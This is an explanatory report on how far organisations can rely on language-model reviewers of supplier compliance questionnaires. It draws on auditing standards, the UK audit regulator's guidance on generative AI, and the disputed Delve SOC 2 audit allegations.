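# When AI Reviews Compliance Questionnaires: How Much Human Reliance Is Justified

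## What does an AI reviewer of compliance questionnaires do, and what is reliance on it?

A compliance questionnaire is a set of written questions that one organisation sends to another before or during a business relationship. The sender uses it to assess risks, such as whether the other organisation protects data, tolerates bribery, deals with sanctioned parties or breaks privacy law. Banks send questionnaires to other banks, manufacturers send them to suppliers, and companies send them to the software firms that will hold their data. Questionnaires are part of third-party due diligence, the checking of outside parties. In the law firm White & Case's *2023 Global compliance risk benchmarking survey* (2023), at least 62% of companies used questionnaires that third parties filled in themselves, both among all respondents and among those with revenues above 50 billion dollars.

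Many organisations now use software to help read compliance questionnaires. An AI reviewer here means a system built on a language model that reads questionnaire answers and the attached evidence and reports on them to a person. Researchers have seldom tested such systems on questionnaires, and most of the evidence on how far that person can rely on the report comes from related work in auditing, law, medicine and security.

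### The questionnaire and its attachments

Some senders write their own questions, but standard forms are common. One is the Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) questionnaire from Shared Assessments, a membership organisation for people who manage supplier risk. According to Shared Assessments' *SIG EV Questionnaire*, it covers 21 risk domains, from access control to privacy and artificial intelligence, and maps to laws such as the EU's data protection regulation. ComplyDog's *What is a SIG questionnaire* puts the full library at 1,855 questions. Senders pick from these, and nobody sends them all. Published lengths for the short version range from 126 to 150 questions, partly because the form changes every year.

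Customers of cloud computing firms often use the Consensus Assessment Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ), a set of yes/no questions. It accompanies a catalogue of 207 controls in 17 domains, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Cloud Controls Matrix and CAIQ v4.1* (2026). A control is a measure that an organisation takes against a risk, such as requiring staff to log in with two factors. A provider can fill in the CAIQ once and show it to everyone, and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers its completed copy for download. Before a bank handles payments for a foreign bank, it commonly asks for the due diligence questionnaire of the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks. That questionnaire covers money laundering controls, sanctions screening and bribery.

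In all these forms the respondent describes itself, which limits what even a perfect reading can establish, so senders also ask for documents. Wolters Kluwer's *Where AI delivers value in third-party risk management* (2026), an article by a vendor of audit software, lists policies, penetration test reports, certifications, audit findings, contracts, financial statements and business continuity plans. The most important attachment is often an attestation report, in which an outside auditor reports on an organisation's controls. For technology suppliers this is usually a SOC 2 report, a format from the American accounting profession.

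Vinita Apte heads vendor security at the company Circle. In a training talk for auditors, *Building and Auditing an AI-Enabled Third Party Security Program*, she estimates that AI saves two to four hours per assessment on reading documents, four to six on analysing risk and about two on writing the report. These are a practitioner's estimates of time saved, and they don't measure how many problems the faster process catches.

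Respondents can also use AI to answer questionnaires. Wolfia's *Do you encrypt data at rest and in transit?* offers them a model answer to that question and advertises software that drafts answers from a company's existing documents. Such a tool is meant to help the respondent return the form quickly and accurately. An AI reviewer helps the recipient judge whether the answer is good enough and whether the evidence supports it. This report covers the recipient's side, though another language model may well have written the text an AI reviewer reads.

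### One answer, step by step

Suppose a payroll software company answers "we encrypt all customer data at rest" and attaches a security policy, a 90-page SOC 2 report and a screenshot of its database settings. Encryption at rest means storing data in scrambled form, so that a thief who copies the disk cannot read it without the key. Products differ in detail, but a typical AI reviewer would handle the answer roughly as follows.

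The system first turns the attachments into text and splits them into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, each labeled with its document name and page number. Splitting can separate a claim from its exception, as when one passage ends with "all databases use strong encryption" and the next begins with "except the archive described below".

Then the system looks for the passages that bear on the question. A common method converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, and picks the passages closest to the question. Other systems search for keywords, or give the model the whole document if it fits. Retrieval is most likely to miss a passage when its wording doesn't show that it is relevant. For example, a search for passages about encryption may miss a sentence saying that nightly copies go to an old file server, while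 an experienced analyst would wonder whether those copies are encrypted.

The language model now receives the answer, the retrieved passages and a requirement to compare them with. The result depends a good deal on how exact that requirement is. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *CEK-03* reproduces the Cloud Controls Matrix's control on data encryption, which requires cryptographic protection of data at rest and in transit, using libraries certified to approved standards. Risk Ledger, a supplier assurance platform, gives respondents a stricter test for a "yes". Encryption must cover all client data in the product, including metadata derived from it, be on by default and follow appropriate standards, which the respondent should describe in a note. Measured against Risk Ledger's wording, the payroll company's sentence covers "all customer data" but doesn't specify whether that includes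 metadata or whether encryption is on by default, and it names no standard.

The attachments may fill those gaps. Thoropass' *Data Encryption at Rest and In Transit Configurations*, a help page for companies preparing for an audit, gives settings from particular Amazon and Microsoft storage services as examples of evidence. According to the page, if a service encrypts by default, documentation of that default is acceptable evidence. The screenshot in our example might therefore be enough for the main database, but it wouldn't show whether the backups are encrypted if they are stored somewhere else.

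The system then issues a finding, its verdict on one answer. A finding is either a flag, meaning the answer shows a problem or needs follow-up, or a clearance, meaning it shows no problem. Ideally, the finding includes a citation, as in "Cleared. The SOC 2 report, page 41, describes encryption of the production database." Apte recommends telling the AI to always cite its sources and allowing it to answer "I don't know".

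Last, the system condenses a few hundred findings into a summary for the person who decides. That person may approve the supplier, ask another question, demand a contract clause or reject the supplier. Apte's design uses several AI agents, with one gathering information, one analysing risk and one drafting an assessment that an analyst reviews. The system may give different results when it reviews the same documents twice. Panelists at a trade conference in November 2026 warned that this randomness can undermine due diligence, according to Compliance Week's *The two sides of the coin in AI risk management* (2026). Auditors who follow Apte's checklist test for it.

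### Errors a person can see and errors a person cannot

An AI reviewer can flag an answer that has nothing wrong with it (a false flag) or clear an answer that contains a real problem (a missed problem).

Some invented numbers show how to count them. Of 200 answers, 20 contain a real problem. The AI reviewer flags 30 answers, of which 16 have a problem and 14 do not, so there are 14 false flags. It clears the remaining 170, and 4 of those are missed problems. Recall is the share of all real problems that the AI reviewer flags:

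recall = 16 / 20 = 80%

The miss rate among clearances is the share of cleared answers that contain a real problem. Lawyers who review documents for litigation call it elusion.

miss rate among clearances = 4 / 170 ≈ 2.4%

Both figures describe the same work, and a buyer who hears only one of them can be badly misled. A system that cleared all 200 answers would have a recall of zero, yet its miss rate among clearances would be only 10%, because 10% of the answers had a problem.

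The other distinction that matters concerns what the person sees. An error of commission is a false statement in the output. An error of omission is the absence of something that belonged there. (Research on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, uses the same two words for the person's own errors: following wrong advice, and failing to act because no warning came.)

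If the clearance cites page 41 of the SOC 2 report and that page is about staff training, the person who opens it will see the error within a minute. But page 41 might describe encryption of the production database, exactly as the finding claims, while on page 63 the auditor notes that the company keeps unencrypted backups. Checking the citation, however carefully, would then reassure the person, because the finding is accurate and nothing in the output points to page 63. The only sure way to discover the problem is to read the report, which is the work the AI reviewer was supposed to save.

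Citations make false statements easy to catch but help much less with omissions. When the AI wrongly flags an answer, a person sees that answer with a reason they can check, but an answer with a missed problem is cleared and looks like every other cleared answer.

Better design helps somewhat. An AI reviewer can report separately on each part of the requirement (all data, metadata, default setting, standard), so that a part without evidence shows up as a blank. Apte suggests that auditors ask whether the AI that monitors suppliers analyses every alert it receives. The owner can similarly compare the number of answers and attachments submitted with the number the AI reviewer processed. This reveals documents that the system never opened, but not pages that it read and misjudged.

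### What reliance means, and four degrees of it

Reliance means acting on a finding without redoing the work behind it. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and a person can have one without the other. The headline of SecurityWeek's *Nobody Trusts the Security Questionnaire. We Rely on It Anyway* (2026) draws this distinction for the questionnaires themselves. An analyst may distrust an AI reviewer and still approve forty of its clearances in a morning because there is no time to check them.

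Reliance can also be partial. Someone who opens the cited page and judges it for themselves redoes the comparison but not the search, so they still rely on the AI reviewer's unstated claim that no other page matters.

How much reliance is justified depends on assurance, meaning how much confidence the evidence justifies in a conclusion. Vendors use the word more loosely. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched Valid-AI-ted, a service in which a language model grades a provider's CAIQ answers one by one, and providers that pass receive a badge. In its announcement, the Alliance promises assurance that the provider performed its self-assessment "with care" and "achieved a robust security baseline". Grading written answers can support the claim about care, but the claim about a security baseline concerns the provider's actual systems, and the Alliance mentions no inspection of those.

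Organisations can put an AI reviewer to four uses, here in order of increasing reliance:

1. Sorting the queue. The AI reviewer ranks questionnaires or answers by apparent risk, and a person reads all of them in that order. A missed problem costs some delay.
2. A second reading after a person's. The person reaches a view first, and the AI reviewer looks for what they overlooked. A missed problem leaves the person's own work standing.
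3. A first reading that a person checks. The person starts from the findings and the citations, so a missed problem gets through unless the check happens to reach it.
4. Clearance with no person reading the answer. Every missed problem gets through, unless something outside the review brings it to light.

Wolters Kluwer and Apte both describe AI doing a first reading for an analyst. Wolters Kluwer writes that analysts begin "with prioritized issues instead of blank pages", and Apte describes a draft that an analyst reviews. Diligent, a vendor of compliance software, also offers clearance without a human reader. It advertises AI-written due diligence reports that "clear low risk assessments automatically" and pass the riskier ones to people, though these reports cover whole third-party profiles rather than single questionnaire answers. Valid-AI-ted comes close to this, since its announcement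 mentions no person who reads the answers before the badge appears. In *Valid-AI-ted*, Reavis (2025), the alliance's chief executive, expected that buyers would soon filter providers by their AI score. A buyer who did so would be relying on findings about answers that perhaps nobody at either organisation had read.

In practice, one of these uses can turn into another, even if a procedure manual keeps them separate. If the AI sorts a queue of 500 questionnaires and the team has time to read only 200, the AI has in effect cleared the other 300. Similarly, if the AI does a first reading and the reviewer opens only the answers it flags, the AI clears the rest without anyone reading them, even though the written procedure has a human checking its work.

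### How common the practice is

The most recent figure comes from a survey that the trade publication Compliance Week reported on 30 November 2026. More than half of the surveyed organisations use AI in third-party due diligence (Jaeger, 2026, *AI gains ground in third-party due diligence as vendor AI oversight trails*). Due diligence also includes searches of news and public records, so the share that uses AI to review questionnaires can be no higher and is probably a good deal lower. The figure does not show how many organisations let AI clear answers without a person reading them.

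Compliance Week's *AI & Compliance Survey* (2026), an earlier poll run with the software firm konaAI, asked 193 respondents about AI tools of any kind. Of these, 83% said that their organisation used them, but only 25.5% said that it did so with strong governance in place. Hodge (2026), in *Compliance spend on AI rising, but fears about accuracy, reliability remain*, reports that spending continues to rise even though many organisations remain wary of the accuracy of the results. Jaeger reports that only 38% of the organisations surveyed track how their own third parties use or govern AI. Most of the others probably do not know whether a person or a language model wrote the answers they receive.

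## How much can a questionnaire prove, even if it is read perfectly?

The payroll company in the example above wrote that it encrypts all customer data at rest. An AI reviewer working from the file can usually tell whether that answer meets the requirement, because it has both texts. It can only partly tell whether the attached documents support the answer, because it can compare them with the answer but can't know whether the respondent picked the one database that looks good in a screenshot. It can rarely tell whether the answer is true of the company's systems. If no attachment mentions the unencrypted backups, a careful human expert will miss them too.

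The evidence therefore sets a ceiling on assurance. In the earlier example, 20 of 200 answers had a real problem. Suppose that 12 of these problems left some trace in the file, such as a vague phrase or an exception in an audit report, and that 8 left none. A reader who makes no mistakes flags the 12 and clears the other 188 answers:

recall = 12 / 20 = 60%

miss rate among clearances = 8 / 188 ≈ 4.3%

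More generally:

recall = share of problems that show in the file × share of visible problems that the reader flags

An AI reviewer that flags 90% of the visible problems would have a recall of 54% here. Flagging every visible problem would add 6 percentage points. Better documents that revealed four of the hidden problems would add 18, with no change to the AI reviewer. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how many real problems can be detected from a questionnaire. But when a vendor compares its product with experts who read the same file, the accuracy figure measures only how well the product reads that file.

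A reader can also refuse to clear an answer that has no independent support. That is often the right finding, but a strict reader would flag most of a typical questionnaire, and someone would then have to collect the missing evidence.

### Why asking is not enough

Auditors use the term "inquiry" for asking people questions, and a questionnaire is written inquiry. Under ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, "inquiry alone ordinarily does not provide sufficient audit evidence" that the accounts are free of material misstatement or that controls work. The American counterpart for listed companies, AS 1105 from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), is firmer: "Inquiry of company personnel, by itself, does not provide sufficient audit evidence" to support a conclusion that a control is effective.

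Both standards govern financial audits. A company that checks its suppliers can accept less assurance, and probably should for low-risk ones such as the firm that waters the office plants. But the reason for the rule still applies. Respondents want the contract, and the person filling in the form may not know the truth, as when a salesperson sincerely believes that the backups are encrypted when they aren't.

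ISA 500 also says that inquiry may produce evidence of a misstatement, even though it can't establish that there is none. Similarly, a flag based on a supplier's admission rests on better evidence than a clearance based on its claim. A supplier that admits it doesn't encrypt its backups is probably right, since the admission could lose it the sale. One that claims to encrypt them would often give the same answer even if it didn't.

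A claim needs corroboration, meaning support from a source other than the respondent's own statement. The privacy group EPIC (2026) made this argument to California's privacy regulator about data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. It urged the regulator to have auditors independently verify the brokers' conclusions, because brokers had shown that they could not report accurately on themselves.

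For tests of controls, the PCAOB's AS 2201 gives an order from least to most evidence: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again. Adapted to the encryption answer, the ranking looks roughly like this, with the weakest evidence at the top:

| Evidence | Example | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | "We encrypt all customer data at rest" | The respondent is mistaken, careless or lying |
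| The respondent's policy | A document requiring encryption | Staff do not follow it |
| A record the respondent selected | A screenshot of database settings | Other systems differ, or the setting has changed since |
| An independent auditor's test | A result in a SOC 2 report | The backups were outside the scope, or the auditor tested poorly |
| Direct testing for the recipient | A specialist inspects the live settings and a sample of backups | The test missed a system, or the supplier changes something later |

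The order is a rule of thumb. For example, a genuine screenshot of the backup server is better evidence about backups than an audit that didn't cover the server.

The row for SOC 2 reports needs a further caution, because the company under audit writes much of the report. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) explains that the auditor writes the opinion at the front and the tests and results further back, while the company supplies a signed assertion, the system description and the list of controls. If page 41, which the AI reviewer cited for encryption, is part of the system description, the citation is to the respondent's own words. The auditor's test of that control would be stronger evidence, but even a report with such tests does not guarantee security. In IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the security adviser Jeff Brown describes a Type II report, the kind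 that covers a period of operation, as an attestation about specific controls during a limited time.

### Do the answers predict anything?

There is little research on this. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared organisations' answers to its cybersecurity self-assessment with their insurance claims. Organisations that reported hardening their systems, which means switching off unneeded functions and tightening default settings, were about one-sixth as likely to have an incident as those that did not. This suggests that self-reported answers are somewhat informative, at least across a large group. The comparison doesn't show how often a particular answer was false, and firms that harden their systems probably do other things well too, which may explain part of the difference.

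Security ratings score organisations on what is visible from the internet, so they don't depend on a respondent's answers. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Yang Liu and colleagues used signs such as misconfigured servers and malicious traffic to forecast security incidents. Their method flagged about 90% of the organisations that had an incident and about 10% of those that didn't. If only a few organisations in a hundred have an incident in the period, most of the warnings are false alarms. The method also can't check anything hidden from outside, such as whether backups are encrypted.

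The most useful study would use inspections to check whether suppliers' security answers were true. No such study seems to have been published.

### The Delve case

In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, alleged that hundreds of SOC 2 reports were worthless. The reports belonged to customers of Delve, an American start-up whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. In late December 2025, an email had told hundreds of those customers that a spreadsheet linking to their audit reports was open to the public. DeepDelver, who claims to work for one of them, then analysed the leaked files with people from other customer companies.

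The central allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions and that audit firms signed them without real testing. Some drafts already contained the test procedures, the results and the auditor's verdict before the customer had supplied a company description, a network diagram or a signature. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak, and 493 contained the same sentence about security software on staff devices. All 259 Type II reports gave identical reasons why the auditor could not test four particular controls, among them that no security incidents had occurred and that there had been no significant changes of personnel or roles.

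Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies all this. The company says it gives auditors access to the evidence and customers a draft, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. It also says that customers can choose their own auditor, and that reports overlap because companies adopt a standard set of controls and auditors supply templates. Delve describes the ready-made board minutes, which DeepDelver calls fake evidence, as starting points for customers to edit.

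Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later took a more apologetic line, conceding in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve offered customers free repeat audits, removed some audit firms from its network and stopped all automation that touched audit workflows. Kaushik also attributed the leak to a cyberattack by someone who had bought Delve's product under false pretences, and said the posts mixed fabrications with data taken out of context. How the files got out doesn't change what they contain, but it is a reason to be careful about which files were selected.

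Much depends on what happened between the draft and the final report. Standard controls can explain why hundreds of system descriptions look alike, but not why a draft would already contain test results, unless the auditor later replaced them with real ones. DeepDelver says audit firms signed the template unchanged, while Delve says the firms did their own testing. The auditors' working papers could show which account is right, but they are not public.

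Since then, outsiders have established little about Delve itself. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that Delve had disappeared from the directory of Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. ComplianceHub reports that Delve is also a defendant in a lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, which recruits people to train AI. The complaint refers to the whistleblower's account, so it isn't independent confirmation. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* confirmed that Delve had handled the security certifications of Context AI, a start-up that later disclosed an incident, but companies with excellent audits have incidents too. No court, regulator or accountancy board appears to have made a public finding on whether the central allegation is true.

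The accounting profession has been clearer about the general problem. A month before DeepDelver's post, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* quoted auditors who warned about cheap template reports. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said that any five reports from a firm producing them would be the same except for the client's logo. The article also warns that a rushed examiner may rely too heavily on inquiry and take the client's word, in which case the "independent" evidence is partly the respondent's own assertion, signed by an auditor.

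The AICPA, the American accountants' body behind SOC 2, followed in May 2026 with an alert to peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the AICPA considers engagements "nonconforming", meaning that they materially fail professional standards, if the auditor has not designed them around the client's own risks and they have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. The guidance limits how far standardisation can serve as a defence, though it isn't a verdict on Delve. Clients may share a list of controls, but the auditor still has to fit the testing to each client.

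The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and is accepting comments on the draft until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). A separate proposal covers how companies describe their systems in SOC 2 reports (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026).

### What one report could have revealed

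A careful reader could find some clues in a single Delve report. Each of the 259 Type II reports listed cybersecurity insurance as a control, then stated that the auditor could not test it because no cyber incidents had occurred. But an auditor can test whether a company has insurance by reading the policy. The sentence about security incidents was also missing a verb ("because there no security incidents"). Altimi (2026), which examined 485 SOC 2 reports that may overlap with the leaked ones, found leftover template text such as "Your Name Here" where a signatory belonged. An AI reviewer could catch all of these if someone told it to compare each control with its test, and it would probably miss fewer of them than a person who had already read dozens of reports that week.

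But these signs show carelessness, and Altimi itself cautions that leftover template text doesn't necessarily mean the controls are absent. A more careful forger would leave no such signs, and even a perfect reader would clear the report.

The sameness shows only when reports are compared. If, generously, 95% of small companies had no significant changes of personnel or roles during a three-month audit period, one report stating this would be unremarkable. So would five, since all five statements would be true with a probability of 0.95^5, or 77%. For 259 independent companies, the probability is 0.95^259, about two in a million. An odd phrase suggests copying after far fewer reports, because two auditors are unlikely to drop the same verb from the same sentence. The AICPA accordingly tells peer reviewers in its alert that a single file is often insufficient, and suggests comparing several,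 often about five.

Few recipients can do this, because SOC 2 reports are restricted and a buyer sees only those of its own suppliers. But a company with hundreds of suppliers may hold a dozen reports from one audit firm that nobody has compared. Software is well suited to comparing them, if the company lets its AI reviewer work across supplier files rather than on one at a time. Public web pages are even easier to compare. Oliver reports in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that DeepDelver examined 322 of the pages on which Delve's customers advertise their security, and 321 listed identical controls.

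Other checks require information from outside the file. IANS advises companies to ask whether an audit firm is accredited, how many clients it audits a year and whether it has business ties to the compliance platform.

### When software writes the answers

DeepDelver's account of the questionnaires is in some ways more relevant here than the leaked reports. When a prospective customer sent a security questionnaire, the writer's company put it into Delve's questionnaire tool, which answered about 70% of the questions. The tool drew on the company's policies, which the company had adopted from Delve's templates. The company knew the policies were inaccurate but lacked the time to rewrite them. The answers therefore claimed that the company had undergone a 200-hour penetration test and regularly practiced restoring backups. By DeepDelver's account, the company had done neither but sent the answers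 anyway.

Kaushik defends the product by citing the same 70% as proof that its AI works. The figure measures how much of the form the software filled in, whether or not the answers were true.

An AI reviewer that received this questionnaire with the policies attached would find that they matched, since the tool had copied one from the other. Agreement between an answer and a policy used to have some value, because two people had often written them at different times and inconsistencies could slip in. If software derives the answer from the policy, there is nothing left to be inconsistent. (Whether AI reviewers also give a confident assertion too much credit is a separate problem, for a later section.)

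Good writing has become weaker evidence for a similar reason. A complete, specific answer used to take effort from somebody who knew the system, so suppliers with the control in place found it easier to write one. Suppose that 80% of suppliers with a control used to give a fluent and complete answer, against 30% of those without it. If 80% of all suppliers have the control, a fluent answer raises the probability that a given supplier has it from 80% to about 91%. If everyone then uses drafting software and the shares rise to 95% and 90%, the same answer raises the probability only to about 81%. These figures are also invented, but any tool that helps both groups write equally well will have this effect.

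Companies pasted old answers into new questionnaires long before language models existed, and an AI tool that draws on accurate, current records may well make fewer mistakes than a tired employee. The recipient can't tell from the text how the answers were produced. Checkable details, such as the date of the last restore test or the name of the firm that did the penetration test, still help, but only if the recipient checks some of them, because a language model can easily make up plausible details.

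### What questionnaires are still good for

DeepDelver's story also contains a decent argument for questionnaires. Many large customers apparently ticked a box without looking at the SOC 2 report, a habit that the law firm Jackson Lewis' *The Delve Scandal* (2026) warns against. Others sent questions and then asked for the penetration test report and the latest risk assessment, and the company realised that answering honestly would endanger the sales. It tried to do the missing work properly, and it lost several deals because the security reviews dragged on. This is one anonymous account, but in it the questions worked as intended once customers asked for the documents behind the answers.

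A questionnaire can also prompt an honest respondent to check its own practices. A company that has never thought about its backups may discover the gap when somebody has to answer a question about them, and fix it before replying. This benefit depends on a person investigating, so it shrinks when software fills in the answer from a policy. The recipient can preserve some of it by asking for a named employee to confirm the few most important answers.

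Questionnaire answers can also create liability. If the contract makes them part of the supplier's promises, a false answer can give the customer a claim for damages or grounds to end the contract. In a 2022 insurance case, Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, to cancel the company's cyber policy after a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had overstated in its application how widely it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The two sides agreed to void the policy.

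A supplier that knows this has a reason to answer carefully, which makes the answer somewhat better evidence. How much better depends on the wording, since "we encrypt all customer data, including backups" is much easier to enforce than "we follow industry best practice". An AI reviewer can help by flagging answers too vague to enforce. Liability is a weaker deterrent for a supplier that is desperate for the sale or has no money to pay damages. The customer may also remain answerable to its own regulators and clients, whatever the supplier promised. And the truth can come out late, as in the Travelers case, where the insurer learned about the logins when it investigated the attack.

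## What do auditing standards say about relying on automated tools?

Auditing standards bind accountants who audit financial statements. A company that reviews its suppliers' questionnaires doesn't have to follow these standards, but they are the best-developed model it has. Auditors have spent decades deciding when they may rely on work they did not do, and in March 2026 the British audit regulator published detailed guidance on relying on work done by language models.

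Auditing standards need some care when applied to questionnaires, because an auditor can demand records and usually tests the same figure in several ways, whereas a supplier risk team often has only the answers and whatever the supplier chose to attach. A questionnaire reviewer probably has at least as much reason for caution as an auditor does wherever the auditing rules call for it. But rules that let an auditor rely on a tool may depend on other audit work that nobody does for a questionnaire.

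### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors give assurance at two main levels. For annual accounts they seek reasonable assurance, which the international standards define as high but not absolute, and they state positively that the accounts give a fair picture. For half-year accounts and many sustainability reports they often give only limited assurance. They do less work, mainly asking questions and looking for figures that don't fit, and accept a higher risk of being wrong. They therefore conclude only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest a material error, meaning one large enough to affect a reader's decisions.

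An AI reviewer's clearance is closer to limited assurance. After reading one form and three attachments, the reviewer can support the conclusion that the file contains no sign of unencrypted customer data, but not that the supplier encrypts all customer data, which is what a green tick beside the answer suggests. Even this comparison overstates the AI's review, because limited assurance still requires an accountant to plan the work, understand the business and investigate further if something looks wrong.

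### The audit risk model

Audit risk is the risk that an auditor approves accounts that contain a material error. Auditors commonly break it down like this:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that an error arises, leaving aside the company's safeguards. Control risk is the chance that those safeguards fail to prevent or correct it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss it. When planning an audit, auditors estimate inherent and control risk, decide how much audit risk they can accept, and work out how low detection risk has to be.

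The same arithmetic works for the payroll company, again with invented numbers. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a company with so many databases and copies leaves some customer data unencrypted at some point, and a 50% chance that its own checks fail to correct this. The customer wants at most a 5% chance of ending up with an approved supplier that has the problem:

detection risk allowed = 5% / (80% × 50%) = 12.5%

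An AI review is one of the customer's procedures, so it affects the detection risk in the formula. Suppose that 40% of such problems leave no trace in the file, as in the earlier example of 20 problems. Even if the AI reads the file perfectly, the overall risk is 80% × 50% × 40% = 16%, and a second reading by a person doesn't lower it. To reach 5%, the customer needs to check something other than the file, for example by having a specialist test the live settings, and that test has to catch about 69% of the problems that leave no trace in the file.

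Two readers who each miss half of all problems will together miss more than a quarter if they both depend on the same incomplete documents. People easily underestimate the combined error rate by multiplying the two individual rates as if the checks were independent.

In practice, auditors mostly use words such as "low" and "moderate" instead of percentages. An appendix to the PCAOB's sampling standard, AS 2315, does write the model as a product, but as a planning aid, not a complete formula.

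### The FRC's guidance on language models

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates auditors in the UK. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) addresses the central teams at audit firms that build AI tools and write the procedures for using them. In *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), ICAEW, an institute of chartered accountants, described the guidance as a world first for audit regulators.

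The FRC sorts the risks to audit quality into three kinds. Deficient output means that the tool gets something wrong.

Misuse of output means reading too much into output that is itself fine. In the FRC's example, a tool checks whether contracts contain leases and summarises the relevant sections. The auditor mistakes this for a summary of the whole contract and never looks for other obligations. A questionnaire reviewer would make the same mistake by reading "the SOC 2 report describes encryption of the production database" as "this supplier encrypts its data".

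Non-compliant methodology means that the firm's procedure falls short of the standards even when the tool works and staff use it as instructed. A company would have a similar problem if it approved payroll suppliers based on their own answers and a clearance of those answers, because reading the answers can't corroborate them. The FRC says AI may make this problem more likely because a tool can cover every item where a person would test a sample, but its results for each item "may be less conclusive" than traditional testing. Reading all 200 answers therefore isn't obviously better than inspecting the systems behind ten of them.

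Within deficient output, the FRC lists five ways in which a language model's text can be wrong. Applied to the payroll company, they differ a good deal in how easily a person can catch them:

| Deficiency | Example | Would opening the cited page reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination: invented information | The finding cites a test of backup encryption that appears in no document | Yes |
| Omission: missing information | The finding leaves out the unencrypted backups on page 63 | No |
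| Distortion: changed meaning or emphasis | "Most databases are encrypted" becomes "databases are encrypted" | Usually |
| Faulty reasoning: a conclusion that doesn't follow | The policy requires encryption, so the finding concludes that the company encrypts | Yes, if the person thinks it through |
| Inconsistency: conflict within the output or with earlier outputs | The same sentence passes for one supplier and draws a flag for another | No, only comparing findings would |

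The FRC attributes these deficiencies partly to the limited amount of text a model can process at once and partly to a lack of "true understanding". Many researchers would dispute the second explanation, but the list of deficiencies is still useful.

A tool's instructions can also make its output deficient. The FRC describes a tool instructed to compare each of a company's controls separately with set criteria and then combine the results. The instructions don't tell it to look for weaknesses that several controls share, so its overall assessment may be too favourable. An AI reviewer that issues one finding per answer can make the same mistake. Ten answers about access, backups and monitoring may each look fine even though all ten controls depend on a single administrator's account.

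The FRC groups the remedies for deficient output under four headings:

- System design and development. Designers can split a task into smaller steps, require a citation for every statement or have one model review another's work.
- Certification. The firm tests the tool for a particular use before releasing it, on ordinary cases, unusual ones and cases that probe known weaknesses. It may test again after a material update.
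- Staff education and governance. The firm teaches staff when to use the tool and how it tends to fail, and may restrict who writes the prompts.
- Human review and oversight. A competent person checks the output or approves steps along the way.

These safeguards can partly substitute for one another. If a tool does consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it, the FRC accepts a lighter human review. If staff write their own prompts, central testing is a less reliable guide to how the tool will perform for them, and the review may have to be more thorough. The FRC adds that some work on each safeguard may be appropriate for every tool, so a firm shouldn't expect good test results to replace people entirely.

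Such a trade is only sound if the human check works about as well as the firm assumes, and the guidance has little on this. Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's Technology Faculty Board, complained that the material on automation bias was "buried in just a single paragraph". The term appears on several other pages, but mostly in reminders to be aware of it. The FRC gives no figures for how often reviewers catch a tool's errors, so a firm can't tell from the guidance how much testing a human check can replace.

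Clark also pointed out that most AI tools in auditing are features of existing products, and would have liked advice on what to ask vendors. His colleague Ian Pay noted that smaller firms lack the specialist teams that the FRC has in mind. Many supplier risk teams are in the same position. They buy the AI reviewer, can't inspect the model's training data and may never see the prompts.

The FRC's general answer to such gaps is to test the outputs more. One way to do this is through what it calls limited deployment, in which a few teams try a tool early, often while still carrying out the old procedure in full. A questionnaire team that ran both for a month or two could count the problems the tool missed and the false flags it raised among the team's own suppliers.

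### Why the FRC's auditor rereads minutes but not contracts

The FRC works through two tools at an imaginary audit firm and reaches opposite answers on whether a person has to repeat the reading.

One tool summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings so that the auditor can spot risks. To limit errors, the tool labels each passage so that the model can cite it, summarises each meeting separately, looks for themes across all the meetings and merges the results. Its designers also prompt the model to include a matter when in doubt. The auditor must still check the summary "by reading the board minutes themselves".

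The other tool picks out sales contracts that carry a higher risk of errors in recorded revenue. The model extracts warning signs from every contract. Some signs are either present or absent, such as a refund clause or a bonus. Others take judgement, such as whether control of the goods passes to the customer over time, and the model evaluates each of these with a separate prompt. Ordinary code turns the results into a risk score, and the auditor tests the contracts that score above a threshold. The firm doesn't require anyone to review the classifications one by one. The auditor checks that the overall result fits what they know of the company and decides the cases the model flags.

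Since no person checks each contract's classification, the firm has to rely on the tool's measured performance. It tests every prompt separately and then the whole tool, on contracts from different industries, with different terminology and with many or few warning signs. Some test contracts are deliberately ambiguous, to check whether the model flags them for human review. The FRC considers performance in such tests "a good proxy" for performance in use. That holds only if the test contracts resemble the real ones, so the firm also sets criteria for which clients auditors may use the tool on.

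The difference is mostly due to what happens after the tool is used, not to importance, since revenue matters at least as much to an audit as board minutes. The contract tool only lists contracts for the auditor to test. Testing them should expose many false flags, and other procedures on revenue may find what the tool missed. The summary of the minutes, however, shapes the auditor's view of where the risks lie, and the auditor may never design a test for a risk missing from that view.

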